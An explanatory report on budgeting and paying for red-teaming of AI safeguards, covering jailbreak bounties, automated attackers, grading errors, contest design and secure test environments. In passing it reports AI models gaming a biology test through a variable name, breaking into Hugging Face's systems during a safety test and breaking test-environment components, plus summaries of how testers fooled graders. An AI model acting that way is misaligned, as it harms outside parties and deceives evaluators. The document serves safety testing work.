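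Expert time is more useful where the safeguards are strong. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker said that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for a narrow set of biology requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Experts can also tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. When SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual refusals, one answer about evading biosecurity screening was the first it had seen get full marks on both criteria. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's experts then noticed possible problems with efficiency and reliability that the marks did not reflect, so it remains uncertain whether the plan was practical.

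A contest can remain useful after it ends, because testers can replay the winning attacks on later models. Gray Swan, a security company that runs such contests, used 1,810 attacks from early 2026 in which planted text tries to hijack an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Replays are cheap, but they test a model only against methods that people have already found.

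### How much effort developers report

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study of crowd work by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, includes unusually full details of effort and pay. It describes 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowd workers, about 50 of whom made roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most of the workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At that rate, the whole collection would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000. The models were much weaker than today's, so the figures are useful mainly as history.

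Later accounts measure effort in units that are hard to compare. The UK AI Security Institute reports that more than 3,700 hours of human red teaming produced only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers. OpenAI counted people for GPT-4 but has since reported the computing time of its automated searches. OpenAI also describes the access and results of the four private firms that tested Astra's safeguards, but not their headcounts, hours or fees.

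Some published hours are a model's running time rather than testers' time. For example, OpenAI reports that the model Astra took 29 hours to break into a test version of a web browser and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI didn't allow them to contribute ideas.

These recent figures don't include costs. If an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour (an assumption), OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours on GPT-5.6 would have cost about $1 million, and the 200,000 it measured for Astra about $300,000. If human testers cost $300 an hour, as in the worked budget, 3,700 hours would cost $1.1 million. An outsider can therefore guess that a serious campaign costs on the order of a million dollars, but can't tell how a company divided the money or whether it got good value. For each source, developers could publish the number of people,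 hours worked, total cost and number of confirmed failure classes without revealing any attack.

### What automation changes

Automated red teaming, in which one model writes the attacks and another judges the answers, can cover more than people can. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful aims, using four families of automated attack. A person who spent ten minutes on each aim would need about 1,300 hours to try one attack on one model.

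*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also automated some of the research. One AI agent reads recent papers about jailbreaks, writes code for the promising ones, and keeps those that succeed often enough in a trial. A second agent chooses attacks for each harmful request, using a record of what worked before. On 240 test requests, the system succeeded 82% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The best earlier method succeeded 67% of the time and needed about 60,000 model calls to prepare, while AutoRedTeamer needed 82 calls.

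Zhou and colleagues claim that AutoRedTeamer cuts computing cost by 46%. That matches the difference between its 14 calls per request on Llama and the 26 calls of an earlier method, so the saving covers running the attacks but not checking by people. On GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer had a success rate of 69%, compared with 76% for an older method, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it reached only 28%. All of these models are now well out of date.

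The largest claim about speed comes from a vendor, Dreadnode. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe their company's product, which takes instructions in ordinary language and sets up the attacks itself. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, another open Meta model, covering 68 harmful goals. The paper's subtitle is "From Weeks to Hours", but the researchers didn't time anyone doing the same job by hand, and they say a full assessment would take days. A saving is plausible for setting up attacks, which used to require a lot of programming.

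*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated system with human experts. With the same number of queries to a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the system found 47 confirmed failures and the experts found 12. Expert-written queries probably cost much more, so the gap per dollar may have been wider. But the system searched only six categories, which its designers had chosen, and 26 of its 47 failures were not high-severity. One unexpected failure that an expert found outside those categories could be worth more than dozens of the system's findings.

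Software can also succeed against strong defences. UK AISI built a fully automated method that got past the Constitutional Classifiers after those 3,700 hours of human effort, and it believes this was the first automated attack to do so. People still had to invent the method, so its success is a weak reason to do without experts.

### Where an automated search spends its money

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Thompson sampling to decide which category of risk an automated attacker should test next. For each category with *n* tests and *f* failures so far, the program draws a random number from a bell-like curve with an average of (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), then tests the category with the highest draw. The curve is wide when there have been few tests. A category with one test and no failures averages 33%, so it still has a good chance of being tested again. After 20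 tests, the average is 41% with eight failures and under 5% with none.

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft found more failures with CART than by replaying a fixed list, for every model they could compare. The difference was largest for agents with tools, where the replays found almost nothing. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category and found no failures. The 13th found one, and from then on CART gave two-thirds of its tests to the two weakest categories.

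A model's weakest category may be the wrong one to pursue for safety. In one of CART's three sets of tests, most of the effort went to cases where models were overconfident or repeated an earlier false claim. A separate budget for catastrophic harms keeps such failures from using up the money meant for testing weapons risks. For other harms, the developer can have the program weight each failure by its severity before it chooses the next test.

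### Judging becomes the bottleneck

Dreadnode's three-hour run produced 573 findings. Checking them at ten minutes each would take a person about 95 hours, more than 30 times as long as the run. Automation reduces the work of making attempts, but somebody still has to triage the results. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect larger automated searches to shift the bottleneck from writing prompts to tasks that include validation.

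The same run shows why people have to check the results. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85% (573 findings divided by 674 attacks). But they also list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so at least 152 findings must have been refusals. The platform graded exactly 152 findings as low severity, which suggests that it counted some refusals as weak successes. The rate is 59.5% if only full jailbreaks count. One model both wrote the attacks and judged them. The researchers warn that such judges can exaggerate severity, for example by scoring a partly safe answer as a full jailbreak, and their product lets people correct the verdicts.

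Grading errors distort results most when failures are rare. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the others. The following table applies these error rates to 10,000 answers.

| Answers that are truly harmful | Answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are truly harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,712 | 89% | 472 |
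| 100 (1%) | 304 | 25% | 24 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 237 | 3% | 2 |

The same judge is quite good on a model with weak safeguards and nearly useless on one with strong safeguards. As safeguards improve, a developer will spend more of its checking time on false alarms unless it also improves the judge.

It can correct the overall failure rate if it knows the judge's errors. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the judge catches and *w* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

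true rate = (flagged rate − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

In the middle row, (3.04% − 2.3%) / (76.4% − 2.3%) recovers the true rate of 1%. But if *w* were really 2.8%, the answer would be about 0.3%. A half-point error in *w* changes the result threefold, so people have to check the flagged answers when the model is strong.

The choice of judge can also change what an adaptive search finds, because the attacker uses the judge's verdicts to choose what to try next. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with every pairing of seven attacking models and seven judges. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks, the rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Longer runs would not have closed this gap, since the rates moved by at most 1.5 points over the last 60 tests.

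Zhang and colleagues attribute 74% of the variation to the attacker, 6% to the judge and the remaining 20% to particular pairings of attacker and judge. The 6% is the judge's average effect over all the attackers. If a judge matters with one attacker and not with another, that difference is counted in the 20% for pairings. Each pairing had only one run, so some of that 20% may be chance.

In a separate check, six other models reviewed 282 of Kimi's verdicts on its own answers and agreed with 98.9% of them. This is reassuring about clear-cut cases, but the check covered only attacks Kimi had written, and the judges' results diverged most on attacks by GPT-5.5. The reviewers were also language models, so they might make the same mistakes as Kimi.

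Some errors are in the test itself, and people find them by reading the transcripts. OpenAI discovered that some versions of Astra had used a variable's name to work out how many correct answers a biology test expected. OpenAI also found that a public grader for a hacking benchmark couldn't reliably identify which flaw an attack had used, so the company had an AI agent re-examine each solution.

A budget should therefore count the cost of each confirmed failure class, including the judge, the reviewers and triage. A second automated judge can cut the reviewers' work. In the 1% case, if its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would reduce flagged answers from 304 to about 64 but raise missed failures from 24 to about 42. A developer can measure the misses by mixing in answers that experts have already confirmed as harmful.

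### An allocation rule

The rule for one source was to stop spending when the next dollar would remove less than a dollar of harm. With several sources and a fixed budget, the developer should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each removes the same amount of harm. If another dollar of expert time would remove $5 of harm and another dollar of automated testing only $2, the developer should move money from automation to experts until those amounts are equal.

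Suppose a developer has $1 million and sets aside $250,000 for retesting. Each source follows the same kind of curve as in the worked budget. Spending *x* on a source removes *V* × *x*/(*K* + *x*) of harm, where *V* is the most it could remove, allowing for imperfect fixes, and *K* is the spending needed to remove half of that. The costs are invented and include judging and triage.

| Source | Most harm it could remove (*V*) | Spending to remove half (*K*) | Harm removed by the first dollar (*V*/*K*) | Best share of $750,000 |
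|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attackers | $2m | $50,000 | $40 | $130,000 |
| Internal staff | $3m | $200,000 | $15 | $240,000 |
| Contracted experts | $4m | $400,000 | $10 | $310,000 |
| Crowd or contest | $1m | $150,000 | $7 | $70,000 |

At this split, the last dollar spent on each source removes about $3.13 of harm, calculated as *V* × *K*/(*K* + *x*)². The first dollar spent on automated attackers removes far more harm than the first dollar spent on any other source, but they get less money than the staff or the experts because they soon run out of things to find. If the total budget were below about $260,000, the crowd or contest would get nothing.

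This split removes about $5.1 million of harm. Dividing the money equally would remove $4.9 million, so a developer that can only guess at the inputs loses little by splitting the budget roughly evenly. Relying on a single source would remove much less harm. Experts alone would remove $2.6 million, and automated attackers alone $1.9 million.

These totals assume that the sources find different failures. If the automated attackers would have found half of the crowd's failures, the crowd's *V* falls to $500,000 and its best share drops from about $70,000 to $11,000. A developer should therefore estimate what a source would add to the others. Two similar automated systems may add little to each other even if both look productive alone. AutoRedTeamer succeeded 75% of the time when Zhou and colleagues gave it only attacks devised by people, 78% with only the attacks its own agent had added, and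 82% with both. The gain is modest, but there was little room for improvement. Changing the attacking model is another fairly cheap way to add variety. In CART's experiment, the average failure rate ranged from 13% with Gemini as the attacker to 58% with GPT-5.5.

The $250,000 reserve comes from a separate estimate. Suppose the developer expects to repair 20 failure classes, half of all repairs fail their retest, and each retest by people who try to get around the fix costs $5,000. Each class then needs two retests on average, so all 20 need 40 retests, which cost $200,000. The other $50,000 pays for replaying every old attack on the version the developer plans to release. Without a reserve, a search that finds many failures would use up the money needed to test the repairs.

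After each block of testing, the developer can use the log to update the estimates and then move money between sources. It should base these changes on how much harm the findings could cause, because counting findings would always favor the automated attackers.

### Testing during training

Evaluators disagree with the usual timing of outside testing as well as the amounts. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that it should happen during training because ["External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm"](S4).

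In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he says that a capable and misaligned model will already do harm in training or internal tests.

The argument is strong for harm that the model does on its own initiative, since that needs no outside user. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because the public can't jailbreak a model before they have access to it. A developer therefore needs early tests of how the model behaves with tools and late tests of how well the finished safeguards resist attack. Tests of an unfinished model go out of date as training continues, so the early ones should be mostly automated, with experts called in when something looks wrong.

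For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. It also built several tests only after training ended, so that training could not have taught the model to pass them. A developer that tests throughout training should hold some tests back for the same reason.

### Paying for a secure place to test

During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, harming an outside company before any release. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the model's stored parameters, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run. It also paused work that didn't meet these requirements until it complied, so the measures caused delays as well as requiring equipment and staff.

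A test environment that can contain one model may not contain the next. OpenAI gave its models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses in its own systems. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says that other layers of protection surround such software, so breaking one component would not amount to an escape. But the developer has to check those layers again for each more capable model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that tighter isolation helps but does not solve the problem.

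Isolation can also make a test less realistic. The current version of one hacking benchmark keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software. This makes escape harder but could hide what the model would do with ordinary internet access. Realistic targets are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save the developer money but put other people's systems at risk.

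People also have to watch the tests. Paying one supervisor $300 an hour to watch all 41 hours of Astra's browser attack would have cost $12,300, and the model could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once.

Most of the cost of a secure test environment is fixed, so the developer can't use the last-dollar rule to decide whether to pay it. Suppose the environment costs $400,000, and $200,000 of agent testing inside it would remove $900,000 of harm. The programme has a net benefit of $300,000, even though the first $400,000 spent removes no harm. Chat-only jailbreak tests need little of this protection, so the developer should charge the cost to the tests that give the model tools. If the developer can't afford to run those tests safely, it shouldn't run them or release the functions they were meant to check.

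## Paying testers

A developer can pay outside testers for their time or for their results, and testers who want the money will adapt their work to the terms.

### What each kind of pay encourages

A developer that pays by the hour can have a tester spend a week on a hard target even if neither of them knows whether it can be broken. If she doesn't break it, the developer knows how many hours she spent trying, which it needs to interpret the result. But she would earn the same for a week of trying old jailbreaks that she knows won't work. A retainer, a regular fee for staying available, has the same weakness, but it lets a tester get to know the safeguards over several launches.

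If the developer pays for each finding, the tester earns nothing for attempts that fail. At $500 for each working prompt, she could find one jailbreak, reword it 99 times and collect $50,000. Paying once for each class of failure prevents this, but she will still prefer five easy classes to one hard one unless the payment rises steeply with severity.

A first-finder prize gives testers no reason to submit variants of an attack, and those who delay may lose to a rival. It works badly for hard targets because testers who suspect they are behind have a reason to quit. A shared prize pool divides a fixed sum among everyone who succeeds. Testers who come second still get paid, but each new winner reduces the others' shares, so testers have a reason to keep their methods secret.

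The table rates how strongly each scheme encourages four kinds of unwanted behaviour. The ratings come from this reasoning and not from an experiment.

| Scheme | Trivial variants | Hoarding | Abandoning hard targets | Effort without results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Weakly | Somewhat, to stretch out the work | Weakly | Strongly |
| Retainer | Weakly | Somewhat, to justify renewal | Weakly | Strongly |
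| Pay per finding | Strongly, unless the developer pays by failure class | Strongly when prices are rising | Strongly | Not at all |
| First-finder prize | Weakly | Weakly | Strongly | Not at all |
| Shared pool | Strongly if each success earns a share | Somewhat, until the deadline | Somewhat | Not at all |

Hoarding means holding back a finding until it is worth more. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. A tester who already had one and expected the increase would have gained on average by waiting, if the chance that a rival would report one first or OpenAI would fix the flaw was below 50%. Before a release, hoarding is especially harmful because the developer may launch the model without knowing about the flaw.

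A developer can discourage testers from hoarding findings by paying extra for early reports or by applying price increases to past ones. When OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026, it applied the new rates to reports still awaiting an award and paid the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days, according to Help Net Security.

### A $50,000 prize, worked through

Suppose 40 testers each spend 100 hours on a model, and each has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Only the first to succeed earns $50,000, the same size as OpenAI's prize. As in the contest for the online shop's flaw, the developer pays only if at least one tester succeeds, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The developer therefore expects to pay about $43,600 for 4,000 hours of work, or about $11 an hour. Each tester has about a 2% chance of earning anything.

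If the developer paid $50,000 for each distinct success, it would expect to pay for two, an average of $25 an hour. To average $100 an hour with a single prize, it would have to offer $400,000 ÷ 0.87, or about $460,000.

| Terms | Average pay per hour | Developer's expected cost | Cost if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to the first success | $11 | $43,600 | $0 |
| $50,000 for each distinct success | $25 | $100,000 | $0 |
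| $459,000 to the first success | $100 | $400,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 for each distinct success | $100 | $400,000 | $0 |
| $60 an hour, plus $80,000 for each distinct success | $100 | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| $100 an hour | $100 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The schemes in the last four rows cost the same on average but divide the risk differently. With a $459,000 prize, nearly all the testers earn nothing, and most people would want higher average pay to accept that risk. With $200,000 for each success, the developer has about a 5% chance of owing $1 million or more. The mixed scheme guarantees each tester $6,000 and also rewards success. It gives the developer a record of hours too, so if nobody succeeds, the developer can interpret the clean result it paid $240,000 for.

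Inviting fewer people would not make the $50,000 prize attractive to ordinary testers. One with a 5% chance of success could expect only $25 an hour, even with no rivals. An expert with a 50% chance could expect about $109 an hour against 39 ordinary testers, so the prize mainly attracts people who have, or think they have, much better odds than average.

Experts also lose interest when a target is hard enough. If a search takes *h* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, and the tester's time is worth *c* an hour, the prize has to be at least *ch*/*p* to be worth pursuing, even if no one else is competing for it. An expert who charges $300 an hour and expects a 10% chance of success after 100 hours would need a prize of at least $300,000.

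### What AI programmes pay

| Programme | Terms as of | Reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal biology jailbreak |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Up to $35,000 each | A new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information |
| 0DIN | June 2026 | $500 to $1,000 | A jailbreak of any of several companies' models |
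| Gray Swan Arena | October 2026 | $300,000 in total | Hijacking AI agents with planted text |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Up to $7,500 | Hijacked agents and other listed problems, but not jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | November 2026 | Up to $172,000 | Security flaws in OpenAI's software |

Testers have to apply for OpenAI's biology programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got the model to answer all five test questions. The July announcement leaves out the word "first". In the worked case, that word makes the difference between $11 and $25 an hour, so a tester should ask before starting whether only the first jailbreak earns the reward. OpenAI may also reward partial success at its discretion.

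Anthropic is clearer about repeat awards, offering up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) says participants also sign an NDA and get free access to a test version of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. Anthropic sets the amount at its sole discretion, using an internal grading scheme that measures how detailed and accurate the answers are.

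This programme grew out of one that Anthropic started in 2024 to test safeguards before deploying them. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered rewards of up to $15,000 then. In a mid-2025 comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks.

0DIN's *Program Scope* lists prices by type of finding. It offers $100 for extracting a model's hidden instructions, $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, and $15,000 for a model's parameters. The jailbreak prices suit quick work on weak models. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is on 0DIN's list, at a cost of about $278 each, so someone with similar tools might make a profit if 0DIN accepted the results as new. A similar search would probably not be profitable on the models that FAR.AI couldn't break. 0DIN also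 refuses jailbreaks about illegal drugs for every Claude model on its list.

Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI fund the shared pool for Gray Swan's contest. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company released new scenarios every week until 2 November, which gave participants a reason to return after solving the easy ones. A human participant must direct each AI agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

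Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. Gray Swan's top performer in 2024 was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking agents takes more technical skill. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into its paid testing work. These could matter as much as the prizes if red teamers are like software bug hunters, who care mostly about experience and reputation, according to Sridhar and Ng.

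OpenAI pays considerably more for flaws in its software. Help Net Security reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its core products and $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses for report quality and loyalty can bring the total to $172,000. The loyalty bonus is somewhat like a retainer because it gives bug hunters a reason to stay with one company, but OpenAI still pays only for results. One justification for the higher rewards is that software flaws are easier to fix completely.

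### Criticism of the programmes

OpenAI's lowest rewards are in its public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays a maximum of $7,500, according to Tom Quinn, writing for the news site Digit. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from before the July increase, reports that this bounty had rewarded only six findings. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products were already robust, but it is also possible that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was rejecting claims to save money.

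Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting reports. The programme may also have made few awards because it is new. The post dates it from July 2025, but OpenAI announced its launch in March 2026, which would have left testers much less time to find anything.

The post also criticises the exclusion of jailbreaks from OpenAI's and Google's public programmes, the limited entry to private ones, and OpenAI's requirement that an agent hijacking work at least half the time. This last rule may be less strict than it sounds, because programme rules quoted in the post say OpenAI accepts less reliable exploits if the impact is high and the researcher can show the result was not a fluke. The post's most practical suggestion is to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the amounts paid, so that testers know what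 is worth their time.

### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two programmes that tested its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a private bounty run through HackerOne. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part.

The testers had to get one of Anthropic's models to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic told the testers how the defences were arranged, and for most of the programme they could submit a second attempt after learning which of their answers had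 passed.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions at half detail, and none contained answers to more than five at full detail. One report seemed to show complete success, but Anthropic had installed the classifiers incorrectly, so some text got through after they had flagged it. In the best reports, testers mostly exploited the grader by making the questions sound innocuous or by getting very long answers that scored points for their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

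The second test, in February 2025, was open to the public. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, says that the test began without prizes. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four entrants did over the next two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic had promised $30,000 but paid the four a total of $55,000.

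| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry | Automated grader available throughout |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Average pay per hour | About $20 | About $15 |
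| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The averages are close to those in the worked case, and most participants probably earned nothing for their attempts. (The private total includes almost $3,000 that Anthropic paid testers to fill in surveys about their hours.)

The two results don't prove that a crowd is better than a selected group, because Anthropic changed several conditions at once. In the private test, the classifiers were so strict that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. By the public test, Anthropic had developed a version that refused far less. The public participants could also check their answers immediately, while Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also notes that outside a demonstration, it could have updated the classifiers as people attacked them.

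The tests show that thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak can be followed within weeks by a success under different conditions. The private result was good evidence about an impractical prototype but much weaker evidence about a system that customers could use. The effect of the prizes is less clear. The first complete successes came three days after Anthropic announced the prizes, but by then people had also had more time to learn.

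Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal of the private test, but it also paid for partial success. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by that goal because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal gaps. Sharma and colleagues worried instead that testers who could collect the money for answers with half the detail had too little reason to look for stronger attacks.

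*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 in later rounds. For the last two systems it tested, Anthropic shifted rewards further towards universal jailbreaks and away from partial ones. Testers could earn a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail in an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic also gave participants practice questions with the marking scheme, which improved the quality of their reports. It replaced free credits with access to a dedicated test model, partly to prevent misuse of its platform.

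Before these changes, testers had found four universal jailbreaks in the older type of classifier system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one in its successor, after 100 hours. Under the new terms, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak in the next version despite a $35,000 prize, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers also found no universal jailbreak in the latest version after 1,736 hours, though Cunningham and colleagues do not report a comparable attempt by the outside experts.

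### Planting a flaw for testers to find

As safeguards improve, testers have more reason to doubt that there is anything to find. If there is a 20% chance that a flaw exists, and a tester has a 5% chance of finding it if it does, a $50,000 prize is worth an average of $500 to her, before allowing for rivals who might find the flaw first. For 100 hours of work, that is $5 an hour. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting a flaw and offering a prize for that too. Testers know that the planted flaw exists, so they don't have to discount its prize for the chance that there is nothing to find.

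In their model, each tester knows what a search would cost her and searches if she expects to earn more than that. One example, with its numbers scaled up to dollars, has two testers and a 50% chance that a real flaw exists. Finding the flaw is worth $200,000 to the developer, who has $50,000 for prizes. A tester who searches has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and her search may cost anything up to $100,000.

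| | Whole budget on the real flaw | About $16,000 of it on a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a tester searches | $12,100 | $22,200 |
| Chance that somebody finds a real flaw | 6% | 10% |
| Developer's expected gain, after prizes | $8,800 | $11,100 |

In this method, the planted flaw is so easy that anyone who searches will find it. Gersbach and colleagues prove that a single easy flaw motivates testers more efficiently than several of different difficulty. They find the method most useful when the developer values discoveries highly or has a small budget. If the real flaw had only a 10% chance of existing, planting one would raise the developer's gain by 32%, but that would be only about $120 because there would be so little to find.

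The main weakness of the model is its assumption that a tester makes one decision to search and then looks for every flaw at once. A real tester could find the easy planted flaw, collect the prize and stop searching. The developer should therefore hide the planted flaw behind the safeguard it most wants tested. For example, engineers could train a test copy of a language model to reveal a harmless code word under certain conditions. They would have to keep the planted flaw out of the version they release.

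Testers also need proof that the developer planted a flaw, especially if nobody finds it. The developer could give everyone an encrypted description of the flaw before the contest and release the key afterwards, or have a notary confirm that the flaw exists. For ordinary software, Gersbach and colleagues suggest a more advanced option, a zero-knowledge proof, which would prove to participants at the start that the flaw exists without revealing where it is.

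The developer can roughly estimate how many people are seriously looking from the number who find the planted flaw. It can also read those people's other reports first, which saves time if most of the reports it receives are worthless.

### Floods of machine-written reports

Language models can now write a plausible bug report in seconds. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used free data-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Months earlier, its maintainer had acknowledged that just reducing the reward would make the programme less attractive to some highly skilled researchers. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, reported that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks.

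Platforms have responded by making it harder to submit reports:

- Immunefi limits newly registered hunters to one report a day until they earn a first payment.
- Cantina takes a deposit with each report, keeps it if the report is spam, and returns it if an unsuccessful report was made in good faith.
- Bugcrowd permanently bans people who submit large numbers of low-effort reports in the hope that some will pay.
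- The Node.js project blocks newcomers with no record of valid reports.

A deposit can deter spam because spammers depend on very low costs. If a machine-written report has a 1% chance of winning $1,000, it is worth $10 on average to the sender, who may as well send thousands. With a $20 deposit that the platform keeps if the report fails, the sender loses almost $10 per report on average. A careful hunter whose honest report has a 5% chance of being mistaken for spam loses only $1 on average from the deposit. But she may not take part if she doesn't trust the platform to judge fairly or has no convenient way to pay.

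Oyama and colleagues model what happens when such rules also drive away good hunters. In their model, experts and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. A rule that takes experts' time or money makes some of them leave, until those who remain can expect to earn enough to make up for it. Attackers don't use the platform, so they don't bear this burden. The company saves money on bounties and triage, but attackers find more of the flaws first.

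In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If triage cost nothing, the rules would raise the company's total costs by 9%. They benefit the company only if its triage burden is above a threshold, which is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack. A company that can adjust its bounty freely never benefits in this example, because it could reduce the number of reports by paying less. The platform might not notice the harm, since each remaining expert wins more often.

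Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the low-quality reports the rules are meant to stop. It is therefore more useful for estimating the rules' drawbacks than for judging whether they are worthwhile. It also assumes that hunters and attackers look for the same flaws, which the evidence on rediscovery only partly supports.

Oyama and colleagues offer a test a company can apply to its own records. A rule certainly helped if its savings were greater than the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the cost of an attack. For example, if a rule saved $200,000 and lost two reports of flaws that would each cost $80,000 if exploited, it was worthwhile even if attackers found both. If each attack would cost $5 million, the test can't show whether the rule helped.

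AI developers have an advantage in handling floods of jailbreak reports, because they can automatically rerun a submitted prompt and reject it if it doesn't work. They still need people to check whether an apparently successful answer is harmful. It makes sense to charge a deposit only when a report reaches human review, so newcomers can try their ideas for free.

### A template of terms

Anthropic's public bounty page mentions neither appeals nor payment deadlines, though participants may receive fuller rules after joining. Both matter to a tester deciding whether to spend 100 hours on a model, because the company that grades her work also pays for it. The template below is for an invited group testing a model before release. It uses the mixed pay scheme from the worked case, with illustrative amounts and deadlines.

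| Term | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The developer names the model version, the safeguards, the test questions and the closing date. It gives 14 days' notice of any change and honours reports that testers send before the change takes effect. Testers may use AI agents if a person supervises them. |
| Basic pay | Each tester earns $60 an hour for up to 100 logged hours, whatever the result. |
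| Proof | The tester sends the full conversation, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes. The developer reruns the prompt 50 times in fresh conversations. It normally requires 25 successes, but accepts fewer if the harm would be severe. A subject expert checks the answers before the developer grants a full award. |
| Full and partial awards | A jailbreak earns $80,000 if it gets all eight questions answered, $20,000 for six or seven, and $5,000 for four or five. The developer publishes the marking scheme and may pay more than these amounts, but not less. |
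| Duplicates | Reports belong to the same failure class if one fix stops them all. The first earns the full award. Anyone who independently reports the same class within 14 days earns a quarter of it, because repeated discovery suggests that attackers will find it too. A report that still works after the fix counts as new. |
| Price increases | If the developer raises an award, it pays the difference to anyone who earned that award in the previous 90 days. |
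| Appeals | A tester has 14 days to challenge a decision. Somebody outside the launch team who did not grade the original report reviews it and gives written reasons within another 14 days. Every six months, the developer publishes the number of reports it accepted, rejected and changed on appeal. |
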